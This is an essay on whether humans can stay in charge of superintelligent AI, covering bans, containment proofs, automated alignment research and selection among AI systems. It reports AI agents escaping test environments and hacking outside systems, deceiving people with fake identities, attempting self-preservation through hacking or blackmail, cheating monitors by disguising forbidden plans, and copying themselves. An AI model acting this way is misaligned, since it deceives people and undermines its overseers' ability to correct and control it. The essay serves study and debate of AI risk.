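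The omission also affected what Russell was willing to recommend, because leaving a tolerable outcome off a list can make a terrible one look like the best available. Trainer records that in 1945 Russell said he would rather see the United States conquer the world and rule it by force than see several independent great powers continue. Once the Soviet Union had the bomb, he gave up on force and put his hopes in the United Nations. Several independent great powers did continue, and few people now would prefer that the United States had conquered the world.

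This is only one case, and it differs from the present one in important ways. Russell gave a date, while people who forecast the end of human rule often give none, so their forecasts can't be proved wrong by a deadline passing. Deterrence also worked between human governments that understood each other fairly well, and it might not work between humans and a superintelligence. A defender of a short list could say that the unresolved situation of 1950 lasted because no party was becoming vastly more capable than the others. That reply is reasonable, but it is an argument about superintelligence that a list of end states can't replace.

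### Mixed futures

Most entries on these lists describe one fate for all of humanity, but different groups might live under different arrangements. One reader of *60+ Possible Futures* complained that its entries were "stereotypes of sorts" and expected a hybrid in which people had enhanced themselves to different degrees, with "some left behind, some simulated, some lazy in paradise".

Davidad raised a similar objection in his August 2026 interview with Faggella, when he refused to accept one role for everyone. A "steward of the flame", roughly, helps to carry life and intelligence forward, while greater minds look after a "ward of the cosmos". The two roles can coexist, since a woman could spend her life helping to design new minds while her brother stayed at home and let machines take care of him. Davidad has lowered his estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe to 5%, according to The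 Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*, so the objection does not come from a committed pessimist.

Small versions of this already exist. Amish communities in Pennsylvania decide which technologies to adopt, and in 1972 the US Supreme Court let Amish parents take their children out of school after the eighth grade. The Amish can run much of their own lives because a country they don't control allows it.

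Suppose one continent bans advanced AI, a second lets AI systems govern it, and the people of a third merge with machines. The first continent will stay human-led only if something stops the other two from overrunning it. A common authority might enforce the borders, and whoever runs that authority would then have the final say over all three. Or each continent might be strong enough to defend itself, so that nobody has the final say. In the six-way sorting above, this second case belongs to the same class as a human zoo, because humans don't direct civilisation as a whole. But the people of the first continent could be living much as people in democracies live now.

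Mixed futures undermine the idea that humanity has to pick one of the remaining classes, since people could pick several. They don't refute the availability premise, because that premise is about civilisation as a whole.

The philosopher William MacAskill would rather put off choosing an end state. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), he argues for delaying events that could force civilisation down one path and suggests four ways to keep options open.

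- Prevent autocracy. A leader with AI systems loyal only to him would no longer need the cooperation of soldiers and officials. MacAskill wants AI systems to follow the law and refuse to help with coups, and he wants armed forces to buy their AI from more than one supplier.
- Delay the division of space. The Sun gives off about a billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth, so a country that claimed the solar system's resources first could outgrow all the others without fighting them. A treaty could restrict such claims, perhaps taking effect once the space economy reached 1% of the size of Earth's.
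- Make major new laws and institutions temporary. They would expire after, say, 20 years unless people renewed them. The founders of Intelsat, which built the first global communications satellite network, began with interim agreements and started to negotiate permanent ones five years later. This helped to persuade countries other than the United States to join.
- Slow the "intelligence explosion", a period of very rapid progress in which AI systems improve AI.

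MacAskill cautions that many of his suggestions may be misguided or even harmful. The conclusion of the four-step argument is that people should choose an end state now, but they may choose better after another fifty years of thought, even if keeping options open only postpones an eventual end state. Someone would have to protect those options from anyone who would gain by closing them, and an authority strong enough to do so might close them itself.

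### Not building superintelligence

Some of the lists include futures in which nobody builds superintelligence. Four of Tegmark's scenarios have no superintelligence, and ten entries in *60+ Possible Futures* are about people preventing AGI. The four-step argument excludes these futures because its first step is that superintelligence comes to exist. That is fine as long as the conclusion keeps the same condition: if superintelligence exists, people must choose among the classes that remain. When writers drop the "if", human rule appears to be excluded already.

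Three recent proposals would keep that decision open, and they ask for quite different things.

The most demanding proposal comes from Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from powerful technology. In *The choice before us*, a chapter of his *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he wants humanity to "close the Gates" to AGI as well as superintelligence. Hard worldwide limits would hold the general capability of AI at about the human level. Companies could still build powerful tools for medicine and research, but not what he calls a successor species. He calls the supposed inevitability of superintelligence "a choice masquerading as fate". Humanity could go beyond the limits later if it had strong guarantees of safety and had held a meaningful global dialogue. One difficulty is defining the limit, because current systems are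 above the human level at some tasks and below it at others.

The institute's own *Statement on Superintelligence*, from October 2025, is narrower. Its signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, defined as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks, but not on developing human-level AI. The prohibition would last until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence would be built safely and remain controllable, and until the public strongly supported building it. The statement leaves open who would judge whether these conditions had been met and who would enforce the ban in the meantime. It has drawn more than 71,000 signatures. Mowshowitz, who signed it, reports in *New statement calls for not building superintelligence* that the institute's polling found 64% of people in agreement and 5% in favour of the status quo. Polls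 like this may overstate support, because people can agree with a ban without having considered what they would give up.

"Pacing the Frontier", an open letter of 28 July 2026, asks for less than either. Its signatories want the US government to back international work on the technical methods and institutions the world would need to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development. They do not ask anyone to slow down now, and The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* confirms that the letter contains no call for a stop or a pause. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes it as a request for the means to slow down if that ever becomes necessary.

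The letter drew attention because of who signed it. All 1,224 original signatories worked at leading AI companies. They included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and both companies endorsed the letter. According to a count in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, about 10% of staff signed at Anthropic, 3% at OpenAI and 2% at Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind. Many of the others may never have seen the letter, so these figures are weak evidence of how many people opposed it.

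Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who thinks superintelligence would probably destroy humanity, complained that the letter was "softpedaling". Its signatories want time to develop security measures, which he considers futile once AI systems start to improve themselves in earnest. But Faggella welcomed the letter. He sees it as an attempt to find a middle ground between two terrible extremes, international tyranny and the release of uncontrollable AGI. So someone who hopes for a successor to humanity can still want to decide when it arrives.

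### Enforcement and delay

The main objection to not building superintelligence is that a ban has to hold everywhere and indefinitely, because a single laboratory could break it. The ban may get harder to enforce as chips become cheaper and programmers learn to do more with fewer of them. Enforcement could also be oppressive. In one entry in *60+ Possible Futures*, a world government prevents AGI by recording every keystroke, voice command and research meeting. A later section discusses whether institutions could be stable enough to enforce a ban indefinitely.

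Competition makes even a short slowdown difficult. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes companies in a situation where each does better by racing whatever the others do, although all would be better off if they all slowed down. Yet OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that one incident had forced the company to pause training. Its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked into at least two other companies, as OpenAI revealed in July 2026. A company can evidently pause for a time after such an incident, but stopping for years while its rivals carry on would be much harder.

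MacAskill thinks governments could do better than the simple version of the dilemma suggests, because they would face it repeatedly and would probably catch each other cheating. Suppose two countries each gain 3 points a year if both go slowly and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gains 5 and the other gains nothing. A country that cheats gains 2 extra points in the first year. After that the other country races too, so the cheater gets 2 points fewer each year than if both had kept going slowly. Cheating therefore leaves a country better off only if the game will probably end before the next year begins.

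Superintelligence could give one country a lasting lead in a single burst of fast progress, leaving its rival no chance to respond. MacAskill recognises this danger, and he doubts that governments could easily enforce laws against improvements in software. He is more hopeful about limits on new chips and power stations, which are easier to see. He also thinks the leaders of both the United States and China would dislike an economy that doubled every six months, since they could easily lose power as a result. Cooperation therefore seems most likely if it starts early, while cheating would bring only a modest advantage.

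A delay can be worth having even if the ban eventually fails. If the ban held for thirty years, people would govern themselves for that time and have thirty more years to research how to control superintelligence. Even a few months might help, if they came at the right time. A commentator whom Mowshowitz quotes used to think that slowing down was pointless, but now thinks six extra months "might decide how this goes", having seen how much AI agents were speeding up the best safety researchers.

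Delay also has drawbacks. About sixty million people die each year, and superintelligence might save many of them. One OpenAI employee who signed "Pacing the Frontier" promised to fight any permanent pause for this reason. Some ways of delaying are also risky. MacAskill suggests that a country or coalition with a large lead would be able to slow down at the crucial moment, but he warns that this might leave a single, extremely powerful group in charge. A long delay under such a group could preserve human rule while most people lost their share of power.

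## Could humans stay in charge of minds more capable than their own?

Many people who doubt that humans could keep the final say start from the premise that the less capable can't govern the more capable for long. The best-known defender of this view is Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks. In August 2026 he told reporters that he didn't believe people could keep control of AI systems by "just outthinking them so they can't escape" (Egan 2026, *Godfather of AI*).

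Hinton also expects that AI systems would try to escape, because he thinks smart ones will quickly develop two subgoals, staying alive and getting more control (Rogelberg, 2025, *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*). Both help with almost any task. For example, a system can't finish its work after someone switches it off. Hinton knows of only one case in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one, a baby controlling its mother.

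Shareholders also control companies whose engineers know far more than they do, and health ministers with no medical training give orders to surgeons. But shareholders can hire other engineers to check their engineers' work, and everybody involved is human. Hinton has in mind a much wider gap than any human institution has ever faced. At a science festival in October 2026, he warned that machines might come to understand things as far beyond people as prime numbers are beyond rats, according to ABC Color's *¿Y si el futuro de la IA es ser como una madre* (2026).

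### What the argument assumes

The step from "more capable" to "in charge" needs several premises:

1. Superintelligence would be far better than humans at planning, persuading and inventing.
2. It would pursue goals over long periods, rather than answer a question and stop.
3. It would want something that its overseers don't want, and the difference would matter.
4. Its abilities would outweigh the overseers' advantages, such as owning the computers and having other AI systems to help them.
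5. The overseers would not notice and correct the difference in time.

("Want" here means only that a system reliably steers towards some outcomes and away from others. It may or may not feel anything.)

People often state the premise about ability and leave the others unsaid. Unstated premises are common in arguments about AI. For *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) used language models to break down the reasoning of guests on Lex Fridman's podcast, and had two people check the results for thirty of the speakers. Of 1,943 conclusions, 76% rested on at least one premise that the speaker never stated.

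Whether humans could stay in charge depends most on what the superintelligence wants. If it wanted humans to decide, its greater ability would make it better at keeping them in charge and would not threaten their control. If it wanted something else, each increase in its ability would make the conflict harder for humans to win.

The premise about advantages can also be disputed. The AI researcher Yann LeCun expects everybody to have a personal AI assistant at least as smart as any AI that tries to manipulate them, and he thinks it will block such attempts much as a spam filter blocks junk mail. He also expects breakthroughs to spread too fast for anyone to gain a lasting lead. If he is right, humans don't have to outthink a superintelligence themselves, because equally capable systems will protect them. This is a good reply to Hinton's claim about outthinking, but it works only if the assistants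 serve their owners' interests, so it too depends on the goals of AI systems.

Roman Yampolskiy, who wants AI to remain a tool, argues in *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* that advanced AI "cannot be fully controlled". Koçak and colleagues describe the argument he gave Fridman, in which he compares permanent control of superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. He says a guarantee of safety would require the most complex software ever written to stay free of bugs for a hundred years or more, with no second chance after an existential failure. During that time the system would be rewriting itself and dealing with malicious people, and it could store parts of its code out in the world, where nobody could verify them.

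The comparison with perpetual motion is too strong, because a perpetual motion machine would break a law of physics, while no known law forbids a superintelligence from behaving well for a very long time. Yampolskiy gives good reasons to think that nobody could guarantee permanent safety. But nobody can guarantee that a bridge will stand forever, and people still build bridges that last for centuries. Not every bug matters, either, since airliners fly safely on software that contains some. The point about second chances is much more serious, because engineers learned to build safe aircraft partly by studying crashes.

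Yampolskiy and LeCun agree that human extinction would be unacceptable, and about the current state of the technology. Koçak and colleagues trace the two men's dispute to different forecasts and beliefs about causes, such as how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from its failures. Events could settle some of this. A long run of small failures that people recovered from would support LeCun, although the next failure might still be one they could not recover from.

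### The halting problem

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) tries to prove that nobody could contain a superintelligence, using a famous result about what computers can and can't work out.

Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to predict correctly, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. If you had such a predictor, you could write a program that runs the predictor on its own code and does the opposite of whatever it predicts, looping forever if the prediction is "stops" and stopping if the prediction is "loops". Either prediction would be wrong, so the predictor can't exist.

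Alfonseca and colleagues apply the result to harm:

1. Suppose there were a perfect harm checker, which could take any program and any input and determine whether running them would harm humans.
2. Pick any program whose stopping you can't predict, and call it the puzzle. Write a second program that runs the puzzle in isolation and then, if the puzzle ever finishes, does something harmful.
3. The second program harms people if the puzzle stops. If the puzzle runs forever, it harms nobody.
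4. By applying the harm checker to the second program, you would therefore learn whether the puzzle stops.
5. You could do this for every puzzle, which Turing proved impossible. So there is no perfect harm checker.

To connect this with superintelligence, they assume such a machine could run any program a computer can run, and that its input could be as complex as the state of the world. They call a machine containable if some control strategy stops it whenever there is reason to predict harm and otherwise lets it act. Since such a strategy needs a perfect harm checker, they conclude that total containment is impossible.

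The proof in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) is sound, but it applies just as well to short programs that a student could write in an afternoon. One example in the paper is a program that searches the even numbers above 2 for one that is not the sum of two primes, and does something forbidden if it finds one. The program is safe only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which mathematicians have failed to prove for almost three centuries. Because the proof holds for such simple programs, it can't show that humans lose control because AI is smarter than they are.

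A month after the paper appeared, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge published *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), which argues that the original paper wrongly applies a result about arbitrary programs to particular ones. No procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof. Similarly, no procedure can judge every program, but engineers can write a particular program whose behaviour they can predict.

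Small programs called busy beavers illustrate the difference. A busy beaver writes the most symbols of any program of its size that eventually stops, and no general method can identify all of them. In an earlier draft, *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016), Alfonseca and colleagues noted that the question was still open even for programs with five internal states, because about 40 cases remained unsolved. In 2024 an online group of mostly amateur mathematicians settled all of these cases and checked the proof by computer, though the general problem remains unsolvable.

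Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate this kind of reply. They accept that engineers can verify restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains, but they think a superintelligence restricted in that way couldn't help with epidemics, poverty or climate change. CSER answers that these problems are not arbitrary, so engineers could build an AI that solves them without running arbitrary programs. CSER's argument is logically stronger, but in practice companies train their AI systems instead of writing them line by line, and then give them tools for writing and running code. Nobody has shown how to make the behaviour of such a system provable.

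A gatekeeper can also refuse every program that it can't prove safe. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because Alfonseca and colleagues require a control strategy to allow everything harmless as well as stop everything harmful. A check that turns away some harmless programs can stop every harmful one. The Linux operating system already checks certain add-on programs this way. Refusing harmless programs means losing some usefulness, and for a superintelligence that loss might be very large.

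Pérez-Acle measured how often the problem comes up. He generated 2.2 million random programs of between 4 and 24 instructions, of which 1.6% were unsafe. Among the longest programs, a test that ran each one for only 8 steps wrongly passed 30% of the unsafe ones. A test of 128 steps missed none. He then wrote programs to defeat particular checkers. Each program ran the checker on itself and did the opposite of the verdict. Seven of his eight checkers failed on these programs every time. The only one that succeeded ran the program for the full permitted time.

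Pérez-Acle concludes that the obstacle is "adversarial, not typical". That is reassuring about ordinary software, but much less so about a superintelligence that wants to get past its overseers, because such a system might behave like the programs he designed.

Size creates another obstacle. Real computers have finite memory, so in principle a checker could go through every state a program might reach. But a program with just 300 bits of memory has more possible states than there are atoms in the observable universe. Pérez-Acle also proves that a checker that is always right must have at least roughly as much memory as the programs it judges. So humans could not rely on a small, perfectly reliable program to judge every possible large one.

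Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, suggest building AI systems from parts that engineers have already proved safe. They also describe a filter program that checks each of an AI model's outputs before release and replaces any that fail its standard with a harmless default. The combined system is guaranteed to meet that standard as long as the model always finishes running. An AI agent that acts in a loop might never finish, so they would force it to stop after a fixed number of steps.

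The filter can only be as reliable as its judge. It is easy to write a judge that checks whether a number lies between 0 and 1, but nobody knows how to write one that checks whether an economic policy will harm people over the next thirty years. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that defining the judge is the main practical difficulty. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes research on formally verified models of how AI systems affect the world. Such models would help, but the paper describes them as challenging to construct. The proofs engineers have today cover much narrower questions.

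*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) uses Gödel's incompleteness theorem to argue that some AI systems could be safe even though their safety can't be proved within a given mathematical framework. The paper presents this as a problem for anyone who wants certainty, but it also means that the lack of a proof is not evidence of danger.

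According to Yuan (2021), Alfonseca himself raised a question that weakens the case against human rule: is it possible to control a human being in all circumstances? It isn't, and no procedure could predict everything that a person with a pencil and enough paper might compute. Yet societies govern millions of people, because most don't want to overthrow the government and those who do face many others of similar ability. We can't determine from computability theory whether AI systems would resemble people in these respects.

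### What would AI systems have to want?

The main reply to Hinton's argument is that human rule could rest on what AI systems want rather than on superior force. Some human institutions already work like this. The British army could easily overpower Parliament, but it has not tried to govern the country since the seventeenth century. Soldiers obey ministers largely because they believe that ministers should be in charge. This example shows that the stronger party doesn't always rule, though armies in other countries have often taken power.

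The comparison with soldiers has limits. Soldiers have families among the people they would be ruling, and a general planning a coup needs thousands of others to go along with it. An AI system might have no such ties, and might be able to copy itself instead of recruiting anyone. But developers can train an AI's motives from the start and examine its internal workings, which no government can do with its soldiers.

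Hinton's own solution is a version of this reply. He wants developers to give AI systems something like a maternal instinct, so that they care about people more than about themselves. "If it's not going to parent me, it's going to replace me," he said, in Rogelberg's report. He also expects that only caring AI systems will be able to protect people from rogue ones, according to BetaKit's *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI*.

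But a baby can get its mother up at night without having the final say on where the family lives or whether it gets vaccinated. By the grades of human-centred future set out earlier, Hinton's proposal offers survival and welfare, and perhaps some self-government on condition of good behaviour, but not human-led civilisation. According to BetaKit, one of his slides expressed the hope that AI would help humans "to realize their full but rather limited potential", which is how a kind guardian might talk about a ward.

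A human-led civilisation would need AI systems that wanted humans to decide, and that accepted correction even when they were sure the humans were wrong. Such deference can conflict with caring about people. A caring AI might stop a country from starting a foolish war, whereas a deferential one would warn the government and then stand aside. People who hope for human rule therefore have to accept some bad decisions that a wise guardian would have prevented. They also have to decide which orders an AI should refuse, since few would want it to help with a massacre.

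Hinton thinks a motive like this could survive in a system that can rewrite itself. A mother may wish she could sleep through her baby's crying, but she wouldn't want to lose the instinct that wakes her, because she knows the baby would suffer. ABC Color reports that he would design AI to feel the same way about its concern for humans. The logic is fairly strong, since a system would judge any change to its goals by the goals it already had. But this also makes mistakes more dangerous, because a system given slightly wrong goals would have the same reason to protect them.

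The objection is that nobody knows how to give a superhuman system the right motives, or how to check that it has them. Developers can reward good behaviour in training, but a system whose only goal is to pass its tests would behave well too. Hinton calls this the "Volkswagen effect", after the carmaker whose diesel engines detected emissions tests and ran more cleanly during them. He also worries that AI systems will start to reason in languages people can't follow, and doesn't think there is much time left to intervene before they do.

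This objection shows that people do not yet know how to align superintelligence, which is a strong reason not to build it until they do. Neither Hinton's argument nor the halting problem shows that alignment has no solution, so people might still find one.

### Evidence from current systems

Research in 2026 gives some reason to think alignment work can speed up. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested whether AI agents could find ways to train bad behaviour out of other models. It covered ten kinds of failure, including deception, flattery and the pursuit of power. For each, five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 read the literature, proposed training methods and tried them on a small open model. Each attempt had about half an hour on a single chip.

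Chen and colleagues scored the agents on how much of the gap between the original model's behaviour and perfect behaviour their methods closed across three to five tests. A method that made no progress on any one test scored zero. The researchers also disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities, and kept one further test hidden from the agents.

The leading method improved on the original model in the hidden test for all ten failures. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger, and mostly held up when another AI system probed the models in longer conversations. Chen and colleagues also paid 28 experienced safety researchers to work for up to eight hours each on an idea of their own. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures the humans had worked on, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to do so. The comparison favoured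 the agents, because they could revise their methods while the humans could not, and because their result was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

Another experiment is more relevant to Hinton's argument, because the weaker system trained the stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which is slightly more capable by one common index. After about 60 hours, Opus scored 65% on an alignment audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full alignment training. So a less capable system can improve the behaviour of a more capable one, at least when the gap is small and people already know which behaviour they want.

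Monitors also caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. Most of these agents reran an unchanged method to try to get a better score by chance, but some disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer. None of this cheating produced a method that Chen and colleagues reported. The count excludes any cheating the monitors missed, and Chen and colleagues accept that their agents were not trying very hard to avoid detection. Two of the three researchers work at Anthropic, which has an interest in showing that alignment can keep up.

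Other evidence from 2026 is more worrying. Egan reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their agents, like OpenAI's, had broken out of test environments that summer and hacked into outside systems. Britain's AI Security Institute found that Anthropic's most advanced model had used fake identities to deceive real people without being instructed to. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel told Egan that the models were amoral rather than evil, because they were only trying to complete their goals. If he is right, an AI system can come into conflict with people just by pursuing a task with too little regard for the limits they have set.

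These incidents support the premise that AI systems will sometimes pursue goals in ways their overseers don't want, but not the premise that overseers can't correct them. The companies found out what had happened, and OpenAI paused training after its incident. In earlier experiments described by Amadori and colleagues, models tried to preserve themselves by hacking or blackmailing their developers, but were not capable enough to succeed.

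None of this settles what would happen with superintelligence. Chen and colleagues could measure progress because people already know what flattery and deception look like in a small model. With a superhuman system, humans might not be able to tell an honest answer from a persuasive false one. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes how alignment could fail even if no AI attempts sabotage. If each generation of AI does the research needed to align the next, some of that research will require judgements that are hard to check, so both humans and AIs could miss a serious error. Everyone would then wrongly trust the next generation. Failing to find a solution would be much safer, because people would know they had failed.

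Failures in current systems are just as inconclusive. A model that breaks rules because it doesn't understand them might stop as it becomes more capable, or it might learn to break them without anybody noticing. Evidence about wide capability gaps would help most, for instance from experiments in which systems try to oversee much stronger ones on tasks where a third party knows the right answers. Even then, extrapolating from the widest gap tested to superintelligence would be a guess.

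### Expert estimates

In 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. It asked how likely it was that human inability to control future advanced AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, and the median answer was 10%. The median was 5% for a broader question about future AI advances of any kind. Loss of control is only one way AI could cause such an outcome, so its probability can't be higher than the total. The answers evidently depended a good deal on the wording, so neither number is a precise estimate.

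Well-known individuals disagree far more. Amadori and colleagues reproduce a list of estimates of the chance that humanity will lose control of superintelligence and die out as a result. LeCun's estimate is 0%, while the AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's is above 95%. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, raised his from 20% in 2021 to 80% in 2023. Anthropic's Dario Amodei gives 10% to 25%, but his range includes deliberate misuse by people.

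The list gives Hinton's estimate as 50%, while Egan gives it as 10% to 20%. When asked about those figures at a conference in Toronto, Hinton said he "optimistically" believed the risk was below 15%. His estimates may differ because he changed his mind or was answering slightly different questions. He has also said that nobody really has a clue what AI will be like in ten years, so his numbers probably don't deserve much weight.

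Most of these figures are about extinction, so they leave out futures in which humans survive but lose the final say. Someone could put extinction at 5% and loss of control at 60%. The figures also leave out the possibility that people lose their influence while AI systems still do as they are told, which the next section covers. Still, most people on the list think humanity has a real chance of avoiding the outcome they fear.

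### Which humans are in control?

Some people think humans have no control to lose. In August 2024 Faggella released an interview with Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, titled "Humanity Never Had Control in the First Place" (My Podcast Data, *Explore every episode of the podcast The Trajectory*).

It is largely true that nobody has ever steered civilisation as a whole. No parliament decided to start the industrial revolution, and the governments that went to war in 1914 did not choose how the next century would go. But people have sometimes changed course on purpose. In 1987 governments agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and the layer is now recovering.

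Humans also have the final say today in the more modest sense that no other kind of being can overrule them. They often use that power badly, or don't use it because they can't agree, but a superintelligence that could veto their decisions would still be new. Sutton's claim is a useful warning against exaggerating how much control humans would give up, but it doesn't show that they couldn't keep what they have.

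The title also leaves open which humans "humanity" means. An AI system that reliably obeyed its operators would give them alone the final say. Amadori and colleagues point out that whoever controlled a superintelligence could probably ignore elections and courts. They also describe a "snap coup", in which a single engineer with a hidden way into the system takes control of both it and the country.

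Solving the technical problem of control could therefore make this political problem worse. If nobody can make a superintelligence obey, no dictator can use one. Once developers know how to make it obey, it matters a great deal whether it obeys a company's chief executive, a president or an elected parliament. The law-abiding AI systems that MacAskill wants would be one safeguard, but somebody would have to build the law into them, and others would have to be able to check the result.

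Spreading control more widely also has a drawback. If a thousand governments, companies and groups each had a superintelligence, no single group could easily dominate the rest. But all of the systems, or at least enough to restrain the others, would need the right motives, and the main worry would be the least careful developer. A single system would be easier to check but far more dangerous if the wrong people controlled it.

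## Would competition push humans aside even if AI systems did as they were told?

Competition could push humans aside even if superintelligent systems reliably did what their operators asked. A bank might let such a system approve loans because its rivals' systems approved them in seconds. A few years later, its managers might let the system set lending policy too, and eventually choose the managers. The humans at the bank would decide less and less, even though the system had followed every instruction. If the same thing happened in companies, ministries and armies everywhere, humans could lose the final say.

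There are two arguments that competition would push humans aside even if AI systems did as they were told. The first treats AI systems as a population under natural selection, and the second starts from the reasons economies and governments have served people.

### Selection among AI systems

Natural selection doesn't require genes, or even life. It occurs in any population that meets three conditions, which the biologist Richard Lewontin formulated:

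1. Variation: members of the population differ in their traits.
2. Inheritance: later members tend to resemble earlier ones.
3. Differences in reproductive success: some variants spread faster than others.

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) argues that AI systems will meet all three conditions for natural selection. Companies, armies and households want different things from AI, so developers will build many kinds of system. Developers also build new models using the designs and data of old ones, and rivals imitate whatever works, so later systems will resemble earlier ones. Users will adopt some systems more widely than others. Hendrycks adds that inheritance requires only that versions resemble each other, not that they literally reproduce. *A niche construction-based approach to evolution by natural selection without reproduction* supports this point with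 simulations meant to show that a population can evolve by natural selection even if its members never reproduce.

Hendrycks worries that competition would spread AI systems that only seem useful, or that are hard to switch off, along with the useful ones. He imagines some companies requiring their AI agents never to break the law, while others require only that their agents avoid getting caught. The second group of agents has more options, so they tend to do better, and competitors copy them.

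He calls such systems "selfish", meaning that they spread at the expense of others, whether or not they intend to. An AI that puts a person out of work is often selfish in this sense. So is one that helps people build AI that is cleverer but harder to understand, according to *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument. The definition also covers a combine harvester, so a selfish system can be obedient and do exactly what its buyer wanted.

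Biologists describe how a trait changes from one generation to the next with the Price equation, which contains no reference to biology:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w × Δz) / w̄

Here z measures the trait in each member of the population, w is the number of copies that member leaves, and a bar marks an average. The first term is the effect of selection, which is positive if members with more of the trait leave more copies. The second term accounts for any change in the trait between a member and its copies.

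Suppose that 10% of AI agents cut legal corners, and that companies make 20% more copies of each of these than of other agents. The corner-cutters' share rises to 11.8% after one round of copying and 81% after twenty. But if developers found and retrained 15% of the corner-cutting copies in every round, this would offset the extra copying and the share would stay at 10%. People could therefore counteract selection without catching every bad agent, but they would have to keep catching enough of them, which gets harder if the agents that escape are the ones that hide their faults best.

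Speed makes this more difficult. Hendrycks thinks millions of AI generations could pass within a human lifetime, because AI systems could design and launch their own successors. He also thinks competition has already weakened some safety properties. Engineers could inspect and explain the rules of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997. The later program AlphaZero, which taught itself by playing millions of games, is stronger and more versatile but much harder to explain. Developers accepted that loss in exchange for better performance.

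This is a fair example of selection against a safety property, but markets don't always work that way. Hendrycks himself points to American commercial aviation, where deaths fell by 95% in twenty years under strict regulation. Aircraft makers compete, but they can't sell a plane that the regulator won't approve. Selection favours whatever customers, courts and regulators reward, so the argument is incomplete without a premise about what they will reward.

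*Instrumental succession*, a paper on the gradual transfer of agency to AI, warns against assuming that AI systems will behave like organisms. Human goals evolved around reproduction, but AI is built by engineers, which is a good reason to doubt that AI systems will start out with a drive to multiply. It is a weaker reply to Hendrycks, because traits can spread without anyone wanting them to, as they do in flu viruses, which have no goals.

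### Who controls the copying?

The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich accept that AI systems evolve in some sense, but deny that this alone makes them dangerous. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), Boudry writes that the danger depends on the selection pressures and on who controls reproduction. Farmers have bred cattle for thousands of years without producing a breed that threatens human control. Some AI developers already use evolutionary methods, in which they vary a system, test the variants and keep the best. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry classes this as domestication because humans set the tests and decide which variants to copy. But in *The Selfish Machine*, he and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that superintelligent systems could pose a grave danger if they went "feral" and reproduced without human supervision.

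*Evolvable AI*, a 2026 paper by the evolutionary biologists Müller and Szathmáry and the AI and robotics specialist Steels, examines how that might happen. It distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, where humans choose which systems to copy, from "ecosystem" scenarios, where systems copy themselves in an open environment and human control erodes. Its main addition to Hendrycks's argument is evidence from decades of experiments with self-copying programs. In ecosystem conditions, even very simple programs reliably evolved cheating, parasitism and deception.

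AI systems might also evolve faster than organisms. Bacteria can pick up genes for antibiotic resistance from other lineages instead of waiting for the right mutation. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* explains that a language model could do something similar by working out which function it needs to survive and then finding code that provides it. Müller and colleagues therefore want controls on replication. They propose that regulators treat variants of a model as genetic material and change the selection pressures so that deceptive systems do badly.

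Boudry thinks Müller, Steels and Szathmáry overstate how close the danger is. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), they answer that some current AI systems have already copied themselves without an explicit instruction, and that others have done so by exploiting weaknesses in the destination computers. They accept that this is not yet a result of evolution, but argue that it opens the way to an ecosystem scenario. They also argue that breeding can go wrong. Breeders judge a complex system by its behaviour, so they may miss a rare, catastrophic failure. Dog breeders fully controlled which bulldogs had puppies, and still produced dogs that struggle to breathe, because buyers liked flat faces.

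Their reply also appeals to precaution. When the possible outcomes include the collapse of society, they write, the only acceptable course is to prepare for the worst outcome that experts consider possible. This is a rule for acting under uncertainty and isn't evidence that the worst outcome is likely. It is also hard to apply until somebody specifies what to measure. Rana and Singh (2026) point out in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* that regulators would first have to know when a system had become evolvable enough to need controls.

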